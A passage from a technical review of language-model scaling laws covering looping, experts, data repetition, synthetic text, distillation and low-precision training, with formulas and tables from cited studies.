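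Besides the limit, the two studies disagree on how much extra passes are worth. For a dense model with four passes, the three extra passes are worth 0.9 of a new block under Schwethelm and colleagues' formula and 0.3 under Chen and colleagues'. The models differed in design, and Chen and colleagues trained theirs on far more text, so it isn't clear which figure would hold for a large model. By either estimate, the extra passes are worth much less than the three new blocks that the same computation could have run.

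Looping can save training compute even when it doesn't reduce the number of stored parameters. In *SMELT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looped the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model twice while closely matching the ordinary version's stored parameters, operations per token and working memory. Across four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 percent less training compute to reach a given loss.

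Schwethelm and colleagues reviewed earlier looped models and concluded that adding passes to a finished model mostly stops helping once the total nears the number used in training.

### Facts need storage

How well stored parameters and computation can replace each other also depends on the task. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday with more computation, so it has to store it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store. They invented people with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities, majors and employers, and trained models on short biographies. Because the facts were random, a model could not infer one from another. Each person's details, excluding the name, amount to about 48 bits. Models of many sizes and shapes learned about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, and about 1 bit after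 seeing it 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of about 4 million people.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, but they measured how much random data a model could memorise, not how many facts it could recall in answer to a question. Models also store facts less efficiently from real training text than from invented biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts useless text with one part useful text, models that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much as they did without the useless text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

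Experts add to a model's storage even when they are idle. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much as a model of the same total size with 32 experts, which used 8.8 percent of its parameters on each token. In a similar test by Zhu and colleagues, repeated passes through looped models did not raise the number of bits stored per parameter. They attribute their models' good results to better use of stored facts.

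### Reasoning gains more from computation

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared dense and mixture-of-experts models of the same total size. The two did equally well on tasks that relied on memory, but the dense models did better on reasoning. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that even among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better. Abnar and colleagues saw a similar gap in reading comprehension, but not in world knowledge or common sense.

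Chen and colleagues' largest experiment shows the same split from the looped side. They trained two mixture-of-experts models with about 1.5 × 10²² operations each. One stored 2.9 billion parameters and made a single pass. The other stored 1.3 billion and, with four passes, used 1.5 times as much computation per token. Their scores, in percent, were:

| Test | 2.9 billion, one pass | 1.3 billion, four passes |
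|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 39.8 | 27.1 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 13.8 | 9.8 |

The looped model's extra passes made up for its smaller number of parameters in reasoning but not in factual recall. It also trained on fewer tokens, about 3 trillion compared with 6 trillion for the other model, which may explain some of the shortfall in recall.

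The evidence on looping and reasoning is still mixed. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) found that adding depth by looping improved performance on simple reasoning tasks 1.19 times as much as adding it with new parameters. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on such tasks or on mathematics problems, perhaps because their models were too small. Sharing parameters even hurt their models less on factual questions than on overall loss, which doesn't fit a simple division between facts and reasoning.

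Sparse models can reason better than dense models trained with the same compute. In Chen and colleagues' tests at 5 × 10²⁰ training operations, models with 0.3 billion active parameters and at least eight experts beat a dense model with 1 billion parameters, both on reasoning and overall. Sparsity hurts reasoning when models are compared at equal loss or equal total size, but at equal training compute the sparse model is also trained on more text.

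The best split between model size and training text also depends on the task. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained dense models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute. They tested them on 19 datasets of factual questions and computer code, using code as a stand-in for reasoning. For a fixed budget, the best model for factual questions was larger, and trained on less text, than the best model for code. The training data, which was 58 percent knowledge-rich documents and 20 percent code, could have caused this difference, so they varied those shares widely at the smallest budget. More data on a skill raised the best model size for it, but at equal shares factual questions still required a larger model than code. Because the models were dense, the experiment doesn't show whether the factual questions benefited from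 the extra storage or the extra computation.

Even the best model size for overall loss therefore depends on the contents of the validation set. When Roberts and colleagues changed that set, the best parameter count moved by more than 30 percent at the smallest budget and by more than 10 percent at the three largest.

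## Unique data against repetition, synthetic text and a teacher's outputs

Training on more text can make up for a smaller model only while unused text remains. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the stock of web text grows by about 3 percent, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. A developer who runs short of fresh text can use more computation instead, by training on the same text again, having a model write more, or training a model to copy a better one's predictions.

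### Training on the same text again

An epoch is one pass through the training text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained over 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that trained for one epoch on 178 billion. By the 2020 power law, a 0.5 percent gap in loss is equivalent to about 10 percent of the compute, so repeated text was slightly less effective than new text.

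Their formula assumes that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the one before. Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. The text is then worth

U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^R]

fresh tokens. Even if the series never ends, it adds up to only U/δ. Muennighoff and colleagues define R* as (1 − δ)/δ and replace the powers with an exponential, which is nearly the same when δ is small:

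D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

D′, the effective data, is the number of fresh tokens that would be as useful as the repeated data, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. A fit to 182 runs gave R* = 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. No amount of repetition can make a text worth more than 16.4 times its length in fresh tokens.

For a developer with 100 billion unique tokens, the fitted constants give:

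| Epochs | Tokens trained on | Effective tokens | Value of a token in the last epoch | Loss due to limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.85 | 0.124 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| 60 | 6 trillion | 1.61 trillion | 0.02 | 0.074 |
| no limit | no limit | 1.64 trillion | 0 | 0.073 |

Going from 16 epochs to 60 nearly quadruples the training compute and lowers the loss by about 0.01. In the journal version of the paper, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) call repetition worthless at 40 epochs, though by their formula a token still has 8 percent of its original value at that point.

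The same equation gives the extra training computation needed to make up for having less unique text. A developer with half as much unique text needs less than 2 percent more training to reach the same effective data. With a quarter of the text, the developer needs 8 percent more, and with a tenth, 45 percent more. With a sixteenth, the developer needs 3.6 times as much training, and with a seventeenth, no amount of training is enough.

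When text is very scarce, extra compute can reduce the loss substantially. For 100 million unique tokens, the compute-optimal model for a single epoch has about 7 million parameters, and its loss was 8.10. Muennighoff and colleagues reduced the loss on the same text to as low as 3.72 by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, which took about 7,000 times the compute. They also found that mixing Python code into English text could double the effective data, even on tests that involved no code.

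The fit is fairly loose, accounting for 78 percent of the variation in loss among the runs used to make it. Muennighoff and colleagues also left out most of the runs in which extra epochs or parameters increased the loss.

### Overfitting, and how to delay it

Kim and colleagues found that repetition can become harmful, whereas in that formula it can at worst become useless. They wanted the lowest possible loss from 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. They started with ordinary settings and a model of 300 million parameters, about 30 times the compute-optimal size for that much text. Its loss on unseen text fell over the first epochs and then rose, because the model was overfitting, or learning details of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Making the model larger didn't help much. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with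 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Stronger regularisation helped. Regularisation keeps a model from fitting its training text too closely, usually through weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. The standard strength of weight decay is 0.1, but the best value for the two largest models was 3.2. When weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs were tuned together, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The curve fitted to these losses levels off at 3.43, while the best loss under the ordinary settings was 3.75.

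Several models together can also learn more from the same text than one model can. Kim and colleagues trained models separately on the same tokens, with different random starting values and a different order of text, and then averaged their predictions. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the 3.43 that a single model would approach at infinite size. The estimated limit is 3.17 when both the number of models and their size keep increasing. One theory is that a single model tends to learn one of several useful patterns in the data, and that separately trained models learn different ones.

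They estimated that the ordinary recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match the loss of the best single model with 1.4 billion parameters, and 3.75 times as much to match five such models together. The extrapolated limits are 2.29 times for one model and 5.17 times for a combination. The savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion unique tokens, and the fitted curves predict no decline beyond that. Still, Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 9,000 times as many.

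These savings take a great deal of computation. Training five 1.4-billion-parameter models for 16 epochs each, as Kim and colleagues' tuning rule prescribes, takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 11,000 times as many as a single compute-optimal epoch on the same 200 million tokens. Once trained, the five models also take five times as much computation to run as one.

The approach also worked in a more practical setting. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of an already trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters for several epochs on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Used together, the copies averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. Extra weight decay made no difference here.

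Other forms of regularisation further reduce the need for unique text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the strong weight decay and also trained each model on a second copy of every input with random tokens hidden. They estimate that adding the second copy was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text, but it requires a second round of computation for every batch.

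### What the 2026 laws add

Several groups have since tried to write a formula that includes the harm. Lovelace and colleagues keep the Chinchilla formula, count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and add a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

D includes the repeats, and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. In a fuller version, R, N and U each have their own exponent, and the penalty grows more than proportionally with the repeats. Even the simple version accounted for 95 percent of the variation in loss across Lovelace and colleagues' own runs with repeated data, compared with 58 percent for the 2023 formula.

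The constants of the fuller version show how the loss can turn upwards. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, they give:

| Epochs | Loss due to limited training | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 percent, which fits what Kim and colleagues found. But it also raised the loss in single-epoch training, so it helps only when a developer repeats text heavily.

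With this formula, Lovelace and colleagues recommend using extra compute to train larger models, and for fewer epochs beyond a certain amount of compute, whereas the 2023 law puts more of it into epochs than into parameters. They trained a model according to each law, using 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Theirs, with 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 epochs, reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the model based on the 2023 law, which had 950 million parameters and was trained for 7 epochs.

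Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the basic constants in the earlier fit. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these constants from the Chinchilla runs, and they fit Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs poorly. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those single-epoch runs, the old formula's discount on extra parameters disappeared and its advice reversed.

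*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also uses effective data, but lets its ceiling vary. Its Compute-Data law applies to any text derived from the original, including repeats and paraphrases. As in the 2023 formula, a derived token is worth nearly as much as a fresh one at first, and less as more derived text is added. But R* is smaller for larger models and for more unique tokens per parameter. For a given original text, these two effects nearly cancel as the model grows, because a larger model has fewer unique tokens per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the fitted constants limit effective data from repetition to about 9 times the original text for a model with 100 million parameters and 5 times for one with 600 million. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the largest model in the fit, gives a limit of about 2.5 times.

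The law divides training into three regimes according to what would lower the loss. In the compute-bound regime, more training on derived text still helps. In the data-bound regime, more derived text no longer helps and only fresh text does. In the model-bound regime, neither kind of text helps and the model has to grow. The compute-bound regime narrows as models and their unique text grow together, so computation would replace data less well in large models than in the small ones used in most experiments.

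Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on fresh text in various amounts, then looked up how much fresh text gave the same loss as each repeated run. A token in its second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about

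2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D again includes repeats. That is 5 or 6 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 300.

They also compared runs on repeated text with runs of the same length on fresh text. The extra loss from repetition rose almost in proportion to R × N/U, the quantity in Lovelace and colleagues' simple penalty. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. With 1 billion unique tokens for every model, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to model size, it stayed close to 4 on web text.

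Under Chai and Xiong's training recipe, only a limited amount of computation is useful for a given amount of text. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. This takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 40 times the compute-optimal amount for a single epoch, and within the range they studied any further computation raises the loss. But they used no weight decay, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that regularisation would raise this limit considerably.

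The effect of repeating data depends on how the repeats are spaced and on the kind of text, as well as on the number of tokens. When Chai and Xiong repeated each chunk of text many times in a row, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same repeats over separate epochs. Computer code also tolerated less repetition than books did.

| Law | Effect of endless repetition | Effect of a larger model on the same text | Where extra computation should go |
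|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Loss levels off at 16.4 times the unique data | Extra parameters lose value | More into epochs than parameters |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Loss rises | Penalty grows | Larger models and eventually fewer epochs |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | Loss levels off at a ceiling that varies | Ceiling hardly changes | Derived text until it reaches its ceiling |
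| Chai and Xiong | Loss rises | Loss rises sooner | About equally into both, up to 5 or 6 epochs |

In all four laws, the first repeats are nearly as good as fresh text and later ones are much worse. Lovelace and colleagues and Chai and Xiong agree that the larger a model is, the fewer repeats of the same text it benefits from. In the Compute-Data law, however, model size makes almost no difference to the value of repeats when the text is fixed.

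Whether the loss levels off or rises depends partly on which loss a study records. Lovelace and colleagues use the loss at the end of each run, while Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss at any point in the run, since a developer can stop training there. The overfitting term in Bryant and Liu's law therefore depends on model size and unique data but not on the number of epochs.

In the Compute-Data law, repeated text loses value faster when a model has more unique tokens per parameter, but Chai and Xiong found the opposite. They attribute the disagreement to the indirect method. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in effective data, and when they applied that method to their own runs they found no consistent trend. Among their repeated runs that had a single-epoch run for comparison, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than one epoch on the same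 text, a result that no formula based on effective data can produce. Their direct measurements look more reliable, but they come from small models trained without weight decay, so how well repetition works in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is still a guess.

### Synthetic text

A developer can also have a model write new training text, which replaces collected data with the computation used to generate it. The generated text may also contain knowledge from the generating model's own training data. If so, the student model learns indirectly from more text than its developer collected, and the saving in data is smaller than it appears.

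Most work on pretraining with synthetic text has so far used rewritten web pages. According to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2024) sped up pretraining about threefold this way, and Kang and colleagues (2025) sped it up five to ten times with a mixture containing about 30 percent rewritten text.

Its own experiments were less favourable. A model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times as questions, tables or other formats. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the maximum benefit from paraphrases was larger than from plain repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, but smaller for models with more than about 190 million. Extrapolating the law to 7 billion parameters predicts almost no benefit from paraphrasing. A stronger model might write more useful paraphrases, but the study tried only one rewriting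 model.

The study also leaves out the computation needed to write the paraphrases. At 2 operations per parameter, the rewriting model needs about 3.4 × 10⁹ operations for each token it writes. Training a model with 50 million parameters on that token takes 3 × 10⁸. For the small models that gain the most from paraphrases, writing the text therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as training on it. A developer can reduce the computation per model by using the same text to train many models.

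Kim and colleagues test more cleanly whether computation alone can replace data, because the models that generated their synthetic text had seen only the same 200 million tokens of original text as the student. They combined eight models of 300 million parameters, had the combination write text from scratch, and trained a student of the same size as each of the eight on a mixture of this text and the original. The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the eight together and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained on the original text alone. It kept 83 percent of the benefit of combining models and needed an eighth as much compute to run.

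A model with 300 million parameters, trained on the original text and on text generated by another model of the same size, outperformed that other model. It reached a loss of about 3.43, the limit for single models of any size trained only on the original text. Mixing in the original text seems to be essential, since other studies have found that models get worse when they train on generated text alone.

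### Distillation, and who pays for the teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the form most common in pretraining research, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas ordinary text shows only the one token that came next. Researchers don't agree on why this helps, but one explanation is the extra information about plausible alternatives.

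In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. A student's loss can therefore be predicted from its size, the number of tokens it trains on and its teacher's loss.

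Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's training stayed below a certain amount of data or compute, which grows with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had uses beyond teaching one student. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, that compute is better used to train the student directly. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always matched distillation, so distillation speeds up learning but doesn't lower the best loss a model can reach.

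A rough count shows how much depends on the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues' largest teacher in one set of experiments had 7.75 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each. Suppose it teaches a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

| What the count includes | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Also running the teacher on the student's text | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
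| Also training the teacher | 9.4 × 10²¹ |

A rule that included only the student's training would count about a sixteenth of the total operations. If ten such students shared the teacher and its stored outputs, the average would be about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per student.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that students got worse when the teacher was too much stronger than they were, because its predictions became too hard for them to imitate. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), with teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the test results of a 1.7-billion-parameter student improved by 4.3 percent with a teacher of the same size, but by only 2.8 percent with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar limit in a later stage of training, where the student learns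 from the teacher's judgements of text the student wrote. A developer with a small model therefore can't keep increasing the savings by using stronger teachers.

Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's parameters, so a company can send questions to a rival's model through its public service and train on the replies, without paying to train its own teacher. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to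 train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

People on the two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The scaling laws can't settle the question, because Busbridge and colleagues gave their students the teacher's full probabilities and measured pretraining loss. A rival's service usually returns only text, which developers can also use in later stages of training.

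## Numeric precision against model size

In the exchange rates so far, every parameter and operation counts the same, however many bits it uses. A developer can also store each number in fewer bits and use the freed memory and compute for a larger model or more training text. Whether this improves the model depends on how much less useful each parameter becomes with fewer bits.

### Storing numbers in 16, 8 and 4 bits

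A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, which sets the rough size, and the rest hold the digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has 8 exponent bits and 7 digit bits. A common 8-bit format has 4 exponent bits and 3 digit bits. A 4-bit format with 2 exponent bits and 1 digit bit can represent only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The gaps between floating-point values widen as the values grow, whereas integer formats space their values evenly.

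The numbers in a model span a much wider range than 4 bits can represent, so each small block of them shares a scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, in which every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a block is 0.12 and the scale is 0.02, dividing by the scale gives 6, which the format can store exactly. A value of 0.047 becomes 2.35, which rounds to 2 and is read back as 0.04, and a value of 0.003 becomes 0.15, which rounds to zero. Because the largest number determines the scale, a single outlier makes the rest of its block less precise.

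Halving the bits in each number halves the memory it takes up and the data that has to move between memory and processor, which saves time and energy. In theory, it reduces the work of multiplication even more, because the number of steps in digit-by-digit multiplication grows with the square of the numbers' length. Nvidia's GB200 chip multiplies matrices twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, and four times as fast in 4 bits. The GB300 is six times as fast in 4 bits as in 16. Whole training runs speed up less because they include work other than matrix multiplication. The formula 6ND gives the same number of operations at any precision, which is why some export rules weight operations by their bit length.

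Developers can quantize a model, which means converting its numbers to fewer bits, during or after training. Post-training quantization compresses a finished model. Quantization-aware training rounds the parameters during training so that the model learns to work with rounded values. This saves no training computation because the multiplications still run in 16 bits. Low-precision training rounds both numbers in each multiplication, which lets the chip run faster. Even then, Nvidia keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because most training updates are far too small to move a parameter from one 4-bit value to the next and would otherwise be lost.

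### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) measures how these savings affect the loss. The team trained 465 models, mostly with 30 million to 220 million parameters and on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, and checked their predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They used integers of 3 to 12 bits as well as 16-bit baselines, and varied the number of bits separately for three parts of the model: the weights (the parameters in its layers), the activations (the values passed from layer to layer) and the key-value cache (values computed from earlier tokens).

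Their law treats a model with fewer bits as a smaller model. It replaces N in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P is the number of bits for each part, and γ measures how sensitive that part is to losing them. Each bracket approaches 1 as the bits increase, so the first few bits matter a great deal and the last few hardly at all. The actual fit also adds a constant to each exponent, which shifts the curves sideways. With those constants included, the share of the parameters that remains effective is:

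| Bits | Weights alone | Activations alone | Key-value cache alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

With the same training text, an 8-bit model needs 1.2 times as many parameters as a 16-bit model to reach the same loss, and takes up about 40 percent less memory. A 4-bit model needs 5.2 times as many parameters as the 16-bit model and takes up 30 percent more memory. Most of the increase in loss at low precision comes from the activations, partly because Kumar and colleagues gave each matrix of activations a single scale but used finer-grained scales for the weights.

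The formula accounted for 82 percent of the variation in loss on runs left out of the fit. A version that also reduced the effective number of training tokens reached 84 percent, but Kumar and colleagues preferred the simpler one.

### The best number of bits

To find the best precision, Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost of an operation is proportional to its bits. Training compute, measured in 16-bit operations, is then

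C = (6/16) × N × D × P

Let f(P) be the share of parameters that remains effective at P bits, as in the last column of the table. Multiplying the number of effective parameters by the number of tokens gives

N_eff × D = (16/6) × C × f(P)/P

The loss depends only on N_eff and D, and the developer can divide their product between them in any way. The best precision is therefore the one with the highest f(P)/P. This ratio doesn't depend on C, so the best precision is the same for every budget.

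With the fitted constants, f(P)/P peaks at about 7 bits, where it is 1.7 times its value at 16 bits. Training at 7 bits is therefore equivalent to training at 16 bits with 1.7 times the compute. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, with ratios of 1.67 at 8 bits and 1.64 at 6, but the ratio falls to 0.77 at 4 bits, which makes training at 4 bits worse than training at 16. Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits. They then trained floating-point models with 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters on equal budgets, and the best precision was again close to that range.

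The result changes if the developer has already fixed the model's size. Extra bits are then the only way to increase the number of effective parameters, and the best precision rises with the logarithm of compute. A small model trained on a lot of text should use more bits than a compute-optimal one.

Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, used the same idea of effective parameters but measured much less damage at 4 bits. They trained Llama-type models at about the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and rounded the weights and activations. Applying the f(P)/P rule to both studies gives:

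| Bits | Effective share, Kumar and colleagues | Gain over 16 bits | Effective share, Frantar and colleagues | Gain over 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 2 | – | – | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.07 | 1.1 |

The two studies agree at 8 bits, but at 4 bits Kumar and colleagues found that trading precision for model size is a loss, while Frantar and colleagues found that it is the best choice. Frantar and colleagues left the attention step in high precision, but that explains little of the gap, because leaving out the key-value cache would raise Kumar and colleagues' 4-bit figure only from 0.19 to 0.23. Most of the difference probably comes from how each study rounded the weights and activations, so the exchange rate at 4 bits depends on technique as much as on the number of bits.

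### Compressing a finished model

Kumar and colleagues' second law covers models that train in 16 bits and have their weights compressed afterwards. Compression adds to the loss by

δ = C_T × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × e^(−P/γ)

where P is the number of bits after compression and the other symbols, apart from N and D, are fitted constants. This fit too has an extra constant in the exponent. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by 5.4. The damage grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens (γ_D is 0.51) and shrinks more slowly with model size (γ_N is 0.34).

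More training text therefore lowers the loss before compression but increases the damage from it. For a model with 1 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits, the fitted constants give:

| Training tokens | Loss due to limited text | Damage from compression | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.167 |
| 100 billion | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.126 |
| 500 billion | 0.028 | 0.144 | 0.172 |
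| 1 trillion | 0.020 | 0.205 | 0.225 |

The sum is lowest at about 96 billion tokens. Beyond that, more pretraining makes the compressed model worse, and a model trained on 1 trillion tokens has a higher loss than one trained on 20 billion. At 8 bits, compression does nearly 900 times less damage, and the turning point moves to about 80 trillion tokens, more than developers use.

The pattern held for three compression methods, from simple rounding to more careful ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model packs more information into its weights the longer it trains, so the same rounding error destroys more. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that random noise does more harm to heavily trained models. Training in low precision gives some protection, because the model adapts to rounding during training. But the figures for 1 billion parameters are extrapolated from models less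 than a quarter of that size, and better compression methods would move the turning point.

Overtraining a small model and compressing it to 4 bits are both common ways to save inference compute. If the law holds for large models, overtraining makes the compression more harmful.

### Damage that more parameters can't repair

If lowering precision has only the same effect as removing parameters, a developer can always make up for it by building a larger model. But later studies find that some of the damage from low precision depends on the training text or doesn't shrink with scale.

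Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, ran 268 experiments with 4-bit weights and activations. The extra loss from quantization fell by 34 percent as models grew from 74 million to 594 million parameters, but rose by 22 percent as the training text grew from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. Frantar and colleagues had found no effect from the amount of text, but they had only compared the compute-optimal amount with twice as much. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' law, which includes this effect, predicted the extra loss with an average error of 4.7 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the effective-parameter formula. Using the smallest blocks instead of the largest removed nearly half of the extra loss.

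Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, found that the amount of training text had a much stronger effect in 366 runs with floating-point numbers. Their formula adds a penalty proportional to D^β/N^α, which grows with the amount of text (D) and shrinks with model size (N). A low-precision model therefore eventually gets worse with more training, even if it isn't compressed afterwards. For a model with 1 billion parameters, they estimate that this happens after 1,730 trillion tokens in 16 bits, 27 trillion in 8 bits and only 0.4 trillion in 4 bits. With the constants from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the turning point for a 4-bit model of that size is hundreds of trillions of tokens. The two laws were fitted to similar ranges of model size and text, but these estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand because the turning point lies far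 outside the data for one of them.

Sun and colleagues estimate that the precision that makes the best use of compute is between 4 and 8 bits for budgets from 10²¹ to 10³¹ operations, and that it rises slowly with the budget. However, they kept the activations in the forward pass at 16 bits because rounding them did too much harm. Chips multiply faster at low precision only when both inputs are in the same format, so this set-up would not deliver all the savings the estimate assumes.

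Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, add a term for an error that neither more parameters nor more text can remove. To see how it arises, suppose the best value of a parameter is 0.25, the loss is the squared distance from it, and rounding allows only 0 and 1. While the rounded value is 0, training pushes the unrounded master copy up. Once the copy passes 0.5, it rounds to 1, and training pushes it down three times as hard. The rounded value keeps switching, spending three quarters of its time at 0 and one quarter at 1. Its average loss is 0.19, three times what it would be if it stayed at 0, and further training doesn't reduce it.

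Their law keeps the coupled form that Videau and colleagues use, with reduced effective values for both N and D, and adds a fixed error for each pass:

L = E + (A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b

Here ρ_N and ρ_D are the effective shares of parameters and tokens, and ε_f and ε_b are the lasting errors from rounding in the forward and backward passes. Across 375 runs with models of up to 910 million parameters and an earlier published set, the law's squared error on held-out runs was as low as one-eleventh that of earlier laws.

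The lasting error changes which precision is best. As models and training text grow, the rest of the avoidable loss shrinks, so a fixed error takes more compute to offset. Suppose 4-bit training leaves a lasting error of 0.02. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, offsetting it would take about 2.2 times as much compute at Chinchilla's scale, and about 7 times as much at 100 times that scale. A fourfold speedup would make up for the error in the first case but not in the second. Kim, Saha and colleagues accordingly predict that the best precision rises with the compute budget, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found it constant.

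*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives one theoretical reason why the empirical laws take different forms. It analyses a much simpler model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Integer rounding makes errors of about the same size for large and small values. In this analysis, those errors hide weak signals and reduce the effective number of parameters, as in Kumar and colleagues' law. Floating-point errors grow with the value and leave the effective number of parameters almost unchanged. Both kinds of rounding reduce the effective amount of data and add an error of their own.

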